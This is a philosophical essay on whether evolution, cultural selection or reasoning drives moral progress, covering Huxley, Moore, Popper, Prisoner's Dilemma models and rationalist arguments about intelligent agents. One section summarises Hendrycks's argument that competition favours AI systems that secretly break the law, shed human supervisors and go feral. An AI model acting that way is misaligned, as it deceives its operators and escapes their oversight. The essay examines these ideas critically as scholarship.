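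Many people at the time believed that natural selection, strictly applied, would mean letting the weak and the sick die. Dewey answered that caring for them is itself a way of winning the struggle for existence. He imagined an early human group considering whether to kill its feeble, sick and aged members to gain an advantage over other groups. Its leader argues against it. He grants that caring for these people uses up food and energy now, but says it will teach the group foresight and thrift, and make its members so loyal that no group without similar habits will be able to withstand them.

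Dewey did not accept that animal impulses are sinful either. He argued that courage, patience and even self-sacrifice draw on the same self-assertion that Huxley condemned, and that an impulse becomes good or bad depending on how people train it. Our impulses formed under older conditions, and he saw the moral struggle as adapting them to present ones. Society does much of this through education and public opinion, which encourage some acts and discourage others. This kind of selection is quicker than natural selection because it can change behaviour within a single lifetime, without anyone having to die. Dewey thought this work would never end. Today's highest ideals could become as much of an obstacle to people millions of years from now as the ape and the tiger are to us. This counts against Spencer's idea of a final harmony as well as against Huxley.

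Dewey shows that Huxley drew the contrast too sharply, since cooperation and care can help a group survive, but he doesn't show that the fittest are the best. In a society that depends on slavery, a trader who separates children from their parents may be very well adapted to its institutions, while someone who helps the children escape is anti-social. Dewey did say that fitness must take account of future changes, because a person fitted only to the present will fail when conditions change. But conditions may change for the worse, and an official who foresees a dictatorship and makes himself useful to it in advance has also adapted to the future.

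The leader's speech has the same weakness. Dewey wrote that sparing the weak would "pay in the struggle for existence as well as be morally commendable", so he treated the advantage and the moral worth as separate merits. If the group found an easier way to train loyal warriors, sparing the weak would no longer give it an advantage, but it would not become wrong. Dewey ended by suggesting that the spiritual life finds its "surest and most ample guarantees" in the discovery that righteousness is bound up with the workings of the universe. His argument supports the weaker claim that evolved creatures can become good by using the impulses evolution gave them.

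### Moore and Broad

Huxley asked whether evolution gives us a reason to call anything good, while the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore asked whether "good" could simply mean "more evolved". In *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore examined the opening of Spencer's *Data of Ethics*. Spencer argued at length that peaceful and cooperative conduct is more evolved, then asserted that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative. Moore found that Spencer had given no reason to think more evolved conduct is better.

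Moore suspected that Spencer missed the gap because he half-consciously treated the two expressions as equivalent. Moore called this kind of mistake, defining "good" as some natural property, the naturalistic fallacy. It differs from the is-ought gap, which concerns what follows from factual premises rather than what a word means.

His open question argument, which he set out earlier in the book, tests any such definition. Applied to "more evolved", it runs as follows:

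1. Suppose that "good" means "more evolved".
2. Then to ask "This conduct is more evolved, but is it good?" is to ask "This conduct is more evolved, but is it more evolved?"
3. Nobody who understands the words can be in doubt about the answer to "This conduct is more evolved, but is it more evolved?"
4. People who understand the words can be in doubt about whether more evolved conduct is good. Someone may agree that a wolf's way of life is more evolved than a cod's, for example, and still wonder whether it is any better.
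5. Therefore "good" does not mean "more evolved".

Moore also explained why the confusion was tempting. People saw that the species they called higher had survived, and some Europeans supposed that "higher races" like their own were outliving others, such as the North American Indians. Moore commented, "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us." He noted that Darwin's theory would explain equally well how a species we think infinitely lower might outlive us as the Earth cooled.

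Moore acknowledged that Spencer elsewhere rejected the equation of "better" with "more evolved" and took pleasure as the test of whether life is good. On that view, evolution is at most a guide to what brings pleasure. But Moore found a further confusion in Spencer's argument that if more evolved conduct produces more life, and life on the whole contains more pleasure than pain, then more evolved conduct is better. This doesn't follow if pleasure is the only good. A hundred years of life with one unit of pleasure a year contains 100 units, while twenty years with ten units a year contains 200, so someone who values only pleasure should prefer the shorter life. To prefer the longer one, Spencer would have to value quantity of life for its own sake, and he gave no argument for that.

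The open question argument is compatible with evolution making things better. Moore allowed that a person can hold without fallacy that evolution has in fact been progress, or that the more evolved usually turns out to be better. He also allowed that we can learn from the theory what is attainable and by what means. But to know that evolution has been progress, we must first know what is good, which is the question we hoped evolution would answer. We must then examine the results of evolution one by one, since some may be no better than what they replaced, or worse.

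C. D. Broad made a similar criticism in his 1944 review of Julian Huxley's *Evolutionary Ethics* in the journal *Mind*. Broad accepted that knowledge of evolution can help us predict the results of our actions, and so help us decide which actions are right if rightness depends on results. But he could not see how we could learn from it which results are good in themselves. The criticism applies to Julian Huxley's advice to realise new possibilities. Nerve gas was a new possibility in the 1930s. Huxley would exclude it because it serves nothing we value, but that judgement does not come from the history of life.

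### Goodness as a natural property

Moore thought his argument showed that goodness is not a natural property, but many philosophers now think he was wrong. William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore's reasoning assumes what it is supposed to prove. Even if goodness were the same thing as pleasantness, a person could still sensibly ask whether it was, just as people can ask whether any two things are the same.

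The American philosophers Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink developed a fuller reply in the 1980s. A fluent English speaker in 1700 could have wondered whether water was H2O, because "water" and "H2O" do not mean the same thing. Chemists later discovered by investigation that water is H2O. In the same way, goodness could be a natural property that people discover by investigation, even if the meaning of "good" leaves the question open.

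Boyd suggested that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, love and physical health, together with whatever makes these things support one another. Brink compared moral facts to a table, which consists of particles even though "table" does not mean "particles". Sturgeon argued that moral properties help explain events, as when a historian explains what Hitler did partly by his moral depravity. If they do, we have a reason to think we can learn about them through observation.

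Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged the comparison with water in the 1990s. They imagined a planet much like ours where people use "good" to guide their conduct and praise one another, but a different natural property governs their use of the word. If those people called some other liquid "water", we would conclude that they were talking about something else. But when they call an act good that we call bad, we seem to disagree with them about the same subject. So "good" may not refer to a natural property the way "water" does. Naturalists have replied, and philosophers still disagree.

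Neither outcome helps someone who wants to define evolution as improvement. If Moore was right, "more evolved" cannot be what "good" means, and goodness is not a natural property of any kind. If the naturalists are right, "goodness is being more evolved" is one hypothesis alongside others, such as "goodness is flourishing". It is weaker than the alternatives, because people who think pain is bad and friendship is good do not change their minds on learning which came later in the history of life.

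Suppose goodness is flourishing, meaning a healthy life among others with one's needs met. Once we have decided whose flourishing counts and how to add it up, we can use observation to investigate whether evolution increases it. Huxley claimed that pain increases in quantity and intensity as animals become more complex, and reaches its highest level in civilised human beings. Spencer's theory requires that more evolved lives be more pleasant on the whole, which Moore called an extremely difficult generalisation to prove. None of the three had measurements to decide between these claims.

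Natural selection could produce either an increase or a decrease in flourishing. It accounts for both of Spencer's examples: cod, which succeed as a lineage although almost every individual dies young, and elephants, which succeed by living long and caring for a few calves. Moore made the same point about Spencer's "evolution" in general. He argued that the term names something that happened under particular conditions, and that under other conditions Darwin's law would make the reverse process just as inevitable.

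## What evolutionary theory can predict about moral change

Biologists can make forecasts about moral change, but these depend on the conditions far more than Spencer allowed when he called progress a necessity.

### Trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked the idea of a law of progress in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. He used "historicism" for the view that social science should discover how history develops and then predict its course. He objected that the evolution of life, or of human society, has happened only once. A description of it, he wrote, "is not a law, but only a singular historical statement". A law covers every case in which certain conditions hold, so people can test it on new cases, whereas a trend is a fact about one period and place and may end when conditions change. Popper warned that a trend that has lasted for thousands of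 years may change within a decade.

He also remarked that someone who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, could not predict that it would turn into a butterfly. This is a good answer to Spencer's comparison of civilisation to an embryo. Biologists can say what an embryo will become because they have seen many others of the same species develop, but we have only one human history to study and no completed ones to compare it with.

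Spencer's law of adaptation leads to justice only if conditions keep rewarding justice. His only basis for expecting them to do so was a trend toward peace and trade, though he believed he was relying on a law.

Popper's second argument is that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and we cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how our knowledge will grow. If we could work out today what we will discover tomorrow, we would have discovered it today. Popper concluded that we cannot predict the future course of history, and that no theory of historical development can predict it as physics predicts the motions of the planets. For example, when Spencer forecast lasting peace in 1879, he could not have taken into account nuclear fission, which physicists discovered in 1938 and which changed how destructive a war between great powers would be.

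Some critics thought Popper had attacked a position that hardly anyone held. The reviewer in *Historical Laws* (1959) often stopped to ask who had held the theory that Popper was refuting so efficiently. An article in Mises Wire mentions the related objection that Popper was wrong to count Marxism as historicism because Marx described tendencies, not inevitable outcomes.

Popper acknowledged that his arguments don't rule out more modest forecasts. An economist can predict that a low ceiling on rents will cause a shortage of flats without predicting whether any government will impose such a ceiling. An insurer can estimate how many of 100,000 drivers will crash next year without knowing which ones. New knowledge, such as how to make better brakes, can upset these forecasts too, but only by changing the conditions they depend on. A claim that moral improvement is likely under stated conditions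 is a forecast of this kind, and Popper gives no general reason to reject it.

### A trend without a drive

A trend can also arise without anything pushing in its direction. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that the growth of complexity in living things is such a trend. Life began about as simple as a living thing can be, so lineages could not become much simpler and survive, but they could become more complex. As lineages multiplied and varied, some did, and the most complex organism alive became more complex over time.

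Gould compared this to a drunk staggering at random along a pavement between the wall of a bar and the gutter. He can't pass through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter, even though he isn't aiming for it.

Suppose a lineage starts at the lower limit and moves one step up or down with each coin toss, but can't go below the limit. After 100 tosses the average lineage will be about eight steps up, and after 10,000 tosses about eighty. The average rises even though a lineage above the limit is as likely to step down as up.

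Gould pointed out that bacteria are still the most common form of life, which is what we should expect if most lineages never moved far from the lower limit on complexity. To find out whether something also drives complexity upward, biologists can look at lineages well above that limit, which have room to become simpler or more complex. Daniel McShea did this in the 1990s by comparing the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors, and he found no general bias toward greater complexity.

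In a review of *Full House*, Richard Dawkins objected that Gould had chosen the wrong measure of progress. He argued that if progress means better adaptation to a way of life, then arms races between predators and prey do drive it, because each improvement on one side puts pressure on the other. Dawkins may be right about eyes and running speed, but arms races also improve weapons, and becoming better at catching prey does not make a predator kinder to it.

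Gould's argument also applies to the trend Stewart describes toward cooperation on larger scales. Human beings once lived in small bands, and a group can't have fewer than two members. If groups merged and split at random, the largest group on Earth would still tend to grow for a long time. So the growth from small bands to huge states does not by itself show that evolution favours size. Stewart does propose a mechanism, the manager who profits from cooperation, but to confirm that it works as he says, he would have to show that large societies grow or merge more often than they break up. Morality is similar, because if a society starts with almost no protection for strangers, nearly any change in how it treats them will be an improvement.

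### A model of selection

Where a drive exists, its direction depends on the conditions, and a small model is enough to show this. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each of them receives:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the partner does, a player gains more by defecting. But two defectors receive only 1 each, while two cooperators receive 3.

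Suppose every individual in a large population is either a cooperator or a defector by nature. They meet at random, play once, and leave offspring of their own type in proportion to their payoffs. If x is the share of cooperators, a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and earns 3, and otherwise earns nothing, so cooperators earn 3x on average. A defector earns 5 with probability x and 1 with probability 1 − x, an average of 1 + 4x. Defectors therefore earn 1 + x more than cooperators, whatever x is, so they always spread.

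If cooperators start at 90 per cent of the population, their share falls to 84 per cent after one generation, 48 per cent after four and less than 1 per cent after eight. The population's average payoff is 1 + 3x − x², where x is the cooperators' share. It falls from almost 3 to about 1, even though selection favours the individuals with higher payoffs in every generation.

Now change one condition. Suppose that with probability r an individual is certain to meet its own type, and that otherwise it meets someone at random. Biologists call this assortment, and Ilan Eshel and Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza analysed its effect on cooperation in 1982. It occurs when animals stay near their relatives, or when people choose partners they know to be honest. The payoffs become:

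- cooperators: 3r + 3(1 − r)x
- defectors: 1 + 4(1 − r)x

Cooperators earn more than defectors when 3r − 1 is greater than (1 − r)x. When cooperators are very rare, x is close to 0, and they spread only if r exceeds 1/3. When they are very common, x is close to 1, and they keep spreading only if r exceeds 1/2. They need more assortment when they are common because a defector who meets someone at random will then almost always find a cooperator to exploit.

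When r is between 1/3 and 1/2, the two types do equally well if the share of cooperators is x = (3r − 1)/(1 − r). Cooperators do better and spread when their share is below x, and they do worse and decline when it is above x, so the population settles at x.

| Assortment (r) | Where the population ends up | Average payoff there |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | no cooperators | 1 |
| 0.4 | one-third cooperators | 1.8 |
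| 0.45 | 64 per cent cooperators | 2.4 |
| above 1/2 | all cooperators | 3 |

The law of selection is the same in every row, but cooperation dies out in one case and takes over in another. A biologist who knows the law and nothing about r can't predict which will happen.

The same arithmetic applies to people who copy whichever behaviour earns more points, but people can also change the payoffs. If they fine each defector more than 2 points, cooperation earns more than defection however common it is, even when people meet at random. Condorcet hoped that better laws would have this effect. But the model doesn't explain why anyone would introduce the fine, or why they would use it only against conduct that deserves it.

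The word "cooperate" can also mislead. In the story that gave the game its name, two prisoners cooperate by refusing to testify against each other, and they may well be guilty. Two firms that fix prices face a similar dilemma, and their customers gain when one of them defects. The payoffs measure only what the players get, so a rise in cooperation may be bad for people outside the game. The model also assumes that both players have equal power, which is often false.

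### Generosity at home and hostility abroad

Evolution may even have made humans generous to their own group because they were hostile to others. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, tested this idea with a computer simulation. They define altruism as benefiting fellow group members while making oneself worse off, and parochialism as hostility toward other groups' members.

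Altruism and parochialism each lower the payoff of the person who has them. An altruist in the simulation gives up 0.01 to produce a common good worth 0.02, but 26 people share the benefit, so less than 0.001 comes back to the altruist. Parochial people miss the gains from dealing peacefully with outsiders. Within a group, then, people who are both tolerant and selfish leave the most descendants.

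The simulated population has 20 groups, and in every generation each group meets another. The meeting is more likely to turn hostile if many members on either side are parochial. Hostility may lead to war, in which only people who are both parochial and altruistic fight, since the others are either friendly to outsiders or unwilling to risk death for their group. War is more likely when one side has a much larger share of fighters, because evenly matched groups avoid it. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on each side die. If the stronger side wins, many of the losing group's other members also die, and the winners' offspring take their places.

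A parochial altruist would leave more descendants if he gave up either his altruism or his hostility to outsiders, even though his group would then be more likely to lose conflicts with other groups. Both traits survive because the groups that win tend to contain many parochial altruists, and the winners' offspring replace the losers.

Over thousands of generations, the population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, only 4 per cent of people were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could move from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, and could also move back. In peaceful periods most people were tolerant but not altruistic. Most moral teachers would want people to be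 both, but people who were both never became common for long.

Choi and Bowles found that the warlike state requires war to kill about 3.6 per cent of people in each generation, less than a third of one estimate for early human societies. They acknowledged that nobody has found genes for these traits, and that they had shown only that such genes could have evolved together. They added that teaching and experience can redirect or even override people's parochialism.

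According to Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, most scholars now find the genetic version implausible because of the extra assumptions it needs. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* gives two rival explanations of human cooperation that don't require war: the need to raise children together and the need to find food together. Böhm and colleagues think the model may still describe how people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations. They tested this in five studies with 1,121 participants, who divided money among themselves, members of their own group and members of another group.

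Two studies each supported half of the prediction. The first was of the Nyangatom, a people in Ethiopia who regularly fight their neighbours. Those near the border, 54 per cent of whom had recently been involved in violence, were more generous to other Nyangatom than those from the interior, where the figure was 16 per cent. But they were no more biased against a hostile neighbouring group. Almost everyone in both places favoured their own people over that group. In the second study, 236 Americans were more biased where they saw a sharper conflict between their own group and its rival, for example between Republicans and Democrats, but they were no more generous to their own side.

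Neither study could show what caused the differences, because the researchers did not control who lived near a war. The American results showed that the same person can be biased against one group and fair to another. The original model cannot represent this because it treats parochialism as a single trait. Across all five studies, the most common combination was generosity to others with impartiality between groups, which appeared in 43 per cent of measurements. These samples of students, football fans and online volunteers do not represent humanity, but they show that many people can be generous without being parochial.

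### Selection against what people value

If selection doesn't always favor what is morally good, continued evolution might destroy the things that make life worth living. Bostrom explored this possibility in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He rejected the view that evolution can be trusted to keep producing valuable forms of life. He called this view Panglossian, after the foolish optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.

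Bostrom described two ways this could go wrong. In the first, people exist as software and can copy themselves or swap parts of their minds. They find it efficient to hand over more and more of their thinking to standard modules, until nothing conscious remains. The economy continues to grow, but nobody is left whose welfare matters. In the second, people stay conscious but give up play, humour, art and friendship. Bostrom suggested that some of these pleasures evolved as displays, because only healthy and clever individuals had effort to spare for them. If future agents can prove their quality with less effort, for example by letting others inspect their code, those who still spend time on such things will lose to those who only work.

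The spread of farming is a milder case from the past. Many early farmers seem to have been shorter and sicker than the foragers before them. But farming could feed more people on the same land, so farming populations grew and took over much of the world.

Bostrom did not predict that either scenario would come true. He thought people could prevent them by changing incentives, for instance by taxing agents who abandon everything but work. He argued that in some circumstances only a singleton could do this. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level, strong enough to prevent threats to its own rule. It might be a democratic world government or a tyranny. Like Huxley's gardener, it would improve the world only if it had a good standard and kept to it.

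Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, objected in 2012 that agents with good values need not lose the competition. Patient agents can expand as fast as their rivals for now and use what they gain to create happiness later, so there would be little selection against their values. This strategy works only if those values survive a long period in which nobody acts on them. The first scenario also depends on whether a mind could lose consciousness and still work as well as before, which is unsettled.

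Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied a similar argument to artificial intelligence. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection needs individuals that differ, later versions that resemble earlier ones, and some variants that spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires DNA, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three. Companies will use many different systems, developers will build new ones from old ones, and users will copy the ones that work best. He compares this to web browsers, where Internet Explorer died out and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

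Hendrycks then argues that the systems that spread will be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. If one company instructs its AI system never to break the law and a rival instructs its own not to get caught, the rival's system has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies will copy it. Competition also pushes companies to remove human supervisors, because they are slow and expensive. And since a generation of software might last minutes, selection could change AI systems far faster than it changes animals. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, he argues, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. He allows that worldwide coordination could stop this process by limiting the competition.

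The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's conditions are too easy to meet to support this conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, but breeders choose which dogs have puppies, whereas no one chooses which wolves survive in the wild. Breeders can choose gentle dogs, so the most successful dog may be the most obedient. Developers can similarly favour docile systems. They can also redesign a system from scratch or borrow a competitor's idea, which wild animals mostly can't do. Boudry and Friederich conclude that fierce market competition need not produce selfish machines.

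They agree, however, that the danger would be grave if very intelligent AI systems were to "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing to survive. Boudry remains sceptical of many other arguments about dangerous AI, but in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) he calls Darwinian selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures.

Boudry and Friederich are right that a breeder can reverse the effect of blind selection. But breeders can select only for traits they look for and can detect, and some have bred dogs to fight. A company that selects for profit may favour an AI system that secretly breaks the law, because the company can see only the profit. Hendrycks's prediction therefore depends on who does the selecting, what they want and how much they can observe.

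### Safety and threat

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell developed a more hopeful conditional theory in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They were responding to what they call evolutionary conservatives, who think natural selection has put firm limits on human sympathy. On this view, our ancestors did well by helping relatives and people who could return the favour, and by distrusting everyone else. Conservatives accept that societies can perhaps extend concern to all human beings or to animals for a while, but think this works against human nature and that societies will eventually slip back.

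Some psychological evidence suggests that sympathy has limits. Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) cites studies in which people felt strong concern for one identifiable victim and noticeably less for two. But Buchanan and Powell point out that many people now accept duties to those who can't repay or threaten them, such as animals and severely disabled people. They call this the inclusivist anomaly, because standard evolutionary explanations of morality don't easily explain it.

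Buchanan and Powell treat hostility to outsiders as a trait that develops only in certain environments. Some water fleas grow defensive spines only if the water carries traces of a predator, so they don't waste resources on spines they don't need. Buchanan and Powell argue that people similarly start to exclude outsiders when they see signs of danger, such as infectious disease, scarce food or violent neighbours. Where people are safe and prosperous, a more inclusive morality can grow. If the danger returns, or enough people believe it has, they exclude outsiders again.

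This theory can explain both moral progress and its reversal. It also explains why propagandists describe minorities as diseased or violent, since an imagined threat may provoke hostility as effectively as a real one. Part of Buchanan and Powell's evidence is research that links hostility toward foreigners to the risk of infection. Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because countries with more disease also tend to be poorer and have weaker governments, and either could cause the hostility. The theory also does little to explain why safe people extend their concern to some groups and not others, such as why prosperous societies still raise animals in factory farms.

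Sauer argues that Buchanan and Powell have conceded too much. Inclusive attitudes matter most where groups are killing or oppressing one another, but people feel least safe in those places, so if the theory is right, inclusion is hardest to achieve there. He gives the example of dense cities, which seem to encourage liberal attitudes, but a society can't build large and prosperous cities until it has brought much of the conflict between its groups under control.

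This objection does not refute the theory, because a bleak prediction may be true. It shows that a society can get stuck, because fear keeps people hostile and their hostility gives others a reason to be afraid. To escape, a society needs something that makes people safer before they become more tolerant.

### Sauer's moderate teleology

Sauer thinks institutions can do this. A court can protect a minority without every citizen feeling sympathy for that minority. Institutions can also give people harmless ways to be partisan. He notes that people will form groups around almost any difference, and that dividing into Manchester United and Liverpool supporters matters much less than dividing by race.

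From this he develops what he calls a moral teleology, the view that social change has a bias toward moral improvement. He rejects iron laws of history and a final perfect state, and he says there are "no guarantees that the arc of history bends towards justice". His claim is that certain mechanisms push societies in a better direction more or less reliably. They include:

- scientific discoveries that discredit supposed differences between groups;
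- social movements that demand equal rights;
- people who try new ways of living and so show that an old restriction was unnecessary;
- growth in the size of societies, which leads people to cooperate with more outsiders on fairer terms.

Sauer's account relies on cultural evolution, in which each generation learns practices from earlier ones, keeps some and drops others. He argues that this selection is not morally neutral, because people have some tendency to keep the arrangements that serve them well and build them into laws, schools and other institutions. A child born today can then benefit from the abolition of slavery without having to discover that slavery was wrong. Progress can accumulate in this way even if people are no kinder than their ancestors.

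Sauer's slogan is a line that Ralph Waldo Emerson quoted in 1841, that things refuse to be mismanaged for long. Emerson wrote that a government which taxes too heavily will collect nothing, and that juries will not convict if the criminal law is too bloody. English juries had done something similar when theft above a certain value carried the death penalty, sometimes declaring stolen goods to be worth just less than that.

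Other writers doubt that people understand culture well enough to steer it. Daniel Kelly and Patrick Hoburg, whom Sauer quotes, point out that institutions often work for reasons nobody fully understands, so reformers may do damage they did not foresee. Sauer accepts this as a reason to reform step by step. He denies that it favours conservatives, since people who try to restore an earlier way of life are also redesigning a culture they don't fully understand, and in new circumstances.

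Popper's objections do not rule out Sauer's view, because Sauer claims a tendency and names the mechanisms behind it. He cautiously predicts that when a society combines the right mechanisms with the right institutions, there will be pressure toward moral gains. He also claims, more boldly, that the overall trajectory of history points toward improvement. This requires societies to keep finding the right combinations and to lose them less often than they find them. Sauer supports the bolder claim with evidence that progress has occurred, but past progress alone can't show that societies will keep doing this.

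The same mechanisms can also cause moral decline. A social movement may demand that the state expel a minority, and a large society may grow by conquest. In cultural evolution, practices persist when people copy or impose them, and powerful people can impose practices that harm others. The English jurors could soften the law because the courts needed their verdicts, but enslaved people had no similar power to block slavery. It lasted for thousands of years, often in societies whose rulers did not see it as mismanagement.

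## Whether an intelligent agent would find moral truth and act on it

If the rulers of slave societies did not see that slavery was wrong, perhaps they had not thought about it well enough. Rationalists in ethics hold that people can discover moral truths by reasoning, much as they discover truths of arithmetic. Some of them infer that an agent who reasoned well enough would find these truths and live by them. The argument runs as follows:

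1. There are moral truths that hold independently of what anyone thinks of them.
2. An agent that becomes intelligent enough will discover these truths, as it discovers others.
3. An agent that sincerely judges an act to be wrong has a motive not to do it.
4. Therefore a sufficiently intelligent agent will act morally.

Premise 1 is moral realism. Premise 3 is moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right or wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to act accordingly. Premise 2 seems natural if we grant premise 1. An agent clever enough to outwit humanity would understand physics, economics and human psychology, and it would be odd if such an agent didn't also understand that torture is wrong.

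The conclusion goes further than the premises, because an agent can have a motive and not act on it. A man who has promised his wife to stop gambling has a motive to stay away from the casino, but he may go anyway. A guarantee therefore also requires the moral motive to outweigh every other motive the agent has.

The online forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* gives a recent version of the argument. It targets the researcher Stuart Armstrong's version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In Armstrong's version, high intelligence hardly limits what final goals an agent could have. The post argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, that moral facts are part of reality, and that believing an act is wrong is a strong reason and motive not to do it. It concludes that a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human one, is "very likely"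 to be moral. A footnote gives two versions of the link between belief and motive. In the first, a moral judgement gives an ideally rational agent a decisive reason to act on it. In the second, it gives a sufficiently rational agent only some motive, which other motives could outweigh, and the writer acknowledges that this does not guarantee moral conduct.

One reader replied that an agent could believe a true moral system forbids an act without judging the act wrong, and could judge it wrong and still do it. Another reader accepted that each step might push agents in a good direction but saw no reason to think the pushes were strong.

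### Singer's escalator

Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, describes how reasoning might lead people to moral conclusions they never set out to reach. He accepts that human altruism began with evolved care for relatives and for people who return favours. The ability to reason evolved too, because it helped people survive. But Singer compares starting to reason with stepping onto an escalator whose top is out of sight, because a person who takes the first step may have to go further than she wanted. As an example, he describes how Thomas Hobbes came across Pythagoras's theorem in a copy of Euclid, declared it impossible, and then traced the proof back through earlier propositions until he had to accept it.

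Singer wrote that "reason can master our genes." In ethics, people take the first step when they have to justify their conduct to the rest of their group. A hunter who wants a larger share of the meat will not persuade anyone by saying that he would enjoy it. He has to give a reason that others can accept, such as that whoever makes the kill deserves more, and he must then accept the same reason when someone else makes the kill. Once he has learned to treat his own interests as one set among many in the group, he can see that his group is also one among many. If he finds no good reason why its members should matter more than outsiders, consistency requires him to extend his concern to other peoples, then to all human beings and to animals that can suffer.

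This account offers an explanation of Buchanan and Powell's inclusivist anomaly, which is people's concern for those who can neither repay nor threaten them. But the hunter starts to reason impartially because he needs the others to agree, and a ruler with enough loyal guards can take the meat without giving a reason.

There is also more than one way to be consistent. Someone who sees no difference between her neighbours and foreigners could care more about foreigners or less about her neighbours. She could also adopt the rule that everyone should put their own people first, which applies to everybody and so is as general as the rule that everyone counts equally. To reject it, she needs the further moral premise that belonging to the same group is not a good enough reason for special treatment. Taylor, in *Is a Philosophical Ethics Possible?*, also compares ethical reasoning to an escalator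 and describes the difficulty of choosing between competing systems of ethics.

### Gewirth's argument from agency

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to show, without a further moral premise, that an agent who refuses to respect other agents contradicts itself. If he was right, any agent, even a burglar, is committed to morality simply by acting.

Gewirth starts from what it is to act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he thinks that every agent regards the purpose of its action as good, in the minimal sense of worth achieving. The burglar thinks this about stealing. Whatever an agent's purposes are, it needs freedom and well-being to achieve them. Freedom means control over one's behaviour through one's own unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health and food. It also includes not suffering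 theft or broken promises, and having the education and income that allow an agent to do more. From its own point of view, Gewirth argues, every agent must therefore accept each of these statements in turn:

1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
2. I must have freedom and well-being.
3. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
5. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

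Up to statement 4, the agent is concerned only with its own success. It has to accept statement 5 because its only ground for claiming the rights is that it is an agent with purposes, and every other agent has the same ground. This leads to Gewirth's supreme moral principle, that agents must act in accord with the rights of the people they affect as well as their own, and must help others obtain freedom and well-being when they can do so without comparable loss to themselves.

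A very intelligent agent might try to stop at statement 4 by saying that it has these rights because of its superior intelligence. Gewirth answered that such an agent would have to accept that it would have no rights if it were less intelligent. It could not accept this, he argued, because it would still need freedom and well-being for anything it wanted to do.

Gewirth tries to avoid the is-ought gap by inferring what agents must accept from what they already accept by acting, rather than inferring rights from the fact that people need things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument, even if it succeeds, therefore proves only that rational agents must hold that all agents have these rights, not that the rights exist.

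Critics mostly reject the step from needing something to having a right to it. Alasdair MacIntyre objected that rights exist only where a society has rules that create them, so an agent can need freedom without being able to claim a right to it. Bernard Williams argued that an agent can want others not to interfere without thinking that they have any reason not to. For example, each player in a chess game needs to keep her king safe, tries to stop attacks on it, and knows that her opponent is in the same position. Neither concludes that she ought to spare the other's king, and there is no contradiction in this. If "should not interfere" in statement 3 only expresses what the agent wants, as it would for a chess player, statement 5 does not follow. If it means that other people have a reason not to interfere, statement 3 does not follow from statement 2.

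Beyleveld (1991) classified all the criticisms Gewirth had received and argued that the resistance came from misunderstandings of his method. Andrew Chitty later attacked the same weak point, saying that an agent claims the rights in statement 4 relative to its own prudence, so it need not grant them to anyone else. Beyleveld and Bos reply in *The Foundational Role of the Principle of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth's Argument*, defending the derivation with the principle that an agent must pursue the necessary means to its ends. But both chess players follow that principle, and it requires each to protect only her own king.

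Even an agent who did contradict itself might not mind. A thief who holds an inconsistent theory of rights can still pick locks.

### Korsgaard on valuing humanity

Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, begins her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) with the human ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, people need reasons, which they get from how they think of themselves, for example as a parent, a doctor or a citizen. A person can give up any one of these identities, but someone who gave up all of them would have no reasons to act. Korsgaard argues that the need for some such identity comes from being human, so anyone who values anything must value their own humanity. She then argues that reasons are public, so if my humanity gives me a reason, you must be able to share it, and your humanity must give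 me one too.

Many critics think the argument fails to show that an agent must value other people's humanity. Allan Gibbard replied in 1999 that a Caligula who aims to cause as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent. G. A. Cohen imagined a Mafioso who struggles to live up to a code of strength and honour, just as other people struggle to be kind. Korsgaard accepted that the Mafioso has obligations of a kind but thought he would abandon his code if he reflected far enough. But if reasons can be private, he can reflect for as long as he likes and still value his own humanity without valuing that of the shopkeepers he threatens.

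### Petersen on learning a goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, cites Gibbard's Caligula and does not rely on Korsgaard. His argument applies to an agent that does not yet know exactly what its goal is. He expects most artificial agents to be like this, because programmers can't write down a complicated goal in full. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, and whether something 20 nanometres long counts if it could never hold paper. So the agent would have to learn what its final goal is.

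Petersen argues that an agent can learn a final goal, even though it needs a standard to judge one goal better than another, and that standard then seems to be its real final goal. He proposes coherence as the standard. An agent can adjust its goals and beliefs until they fit together, with all of them open to revision. He thinks people do this when they work out what they really want.

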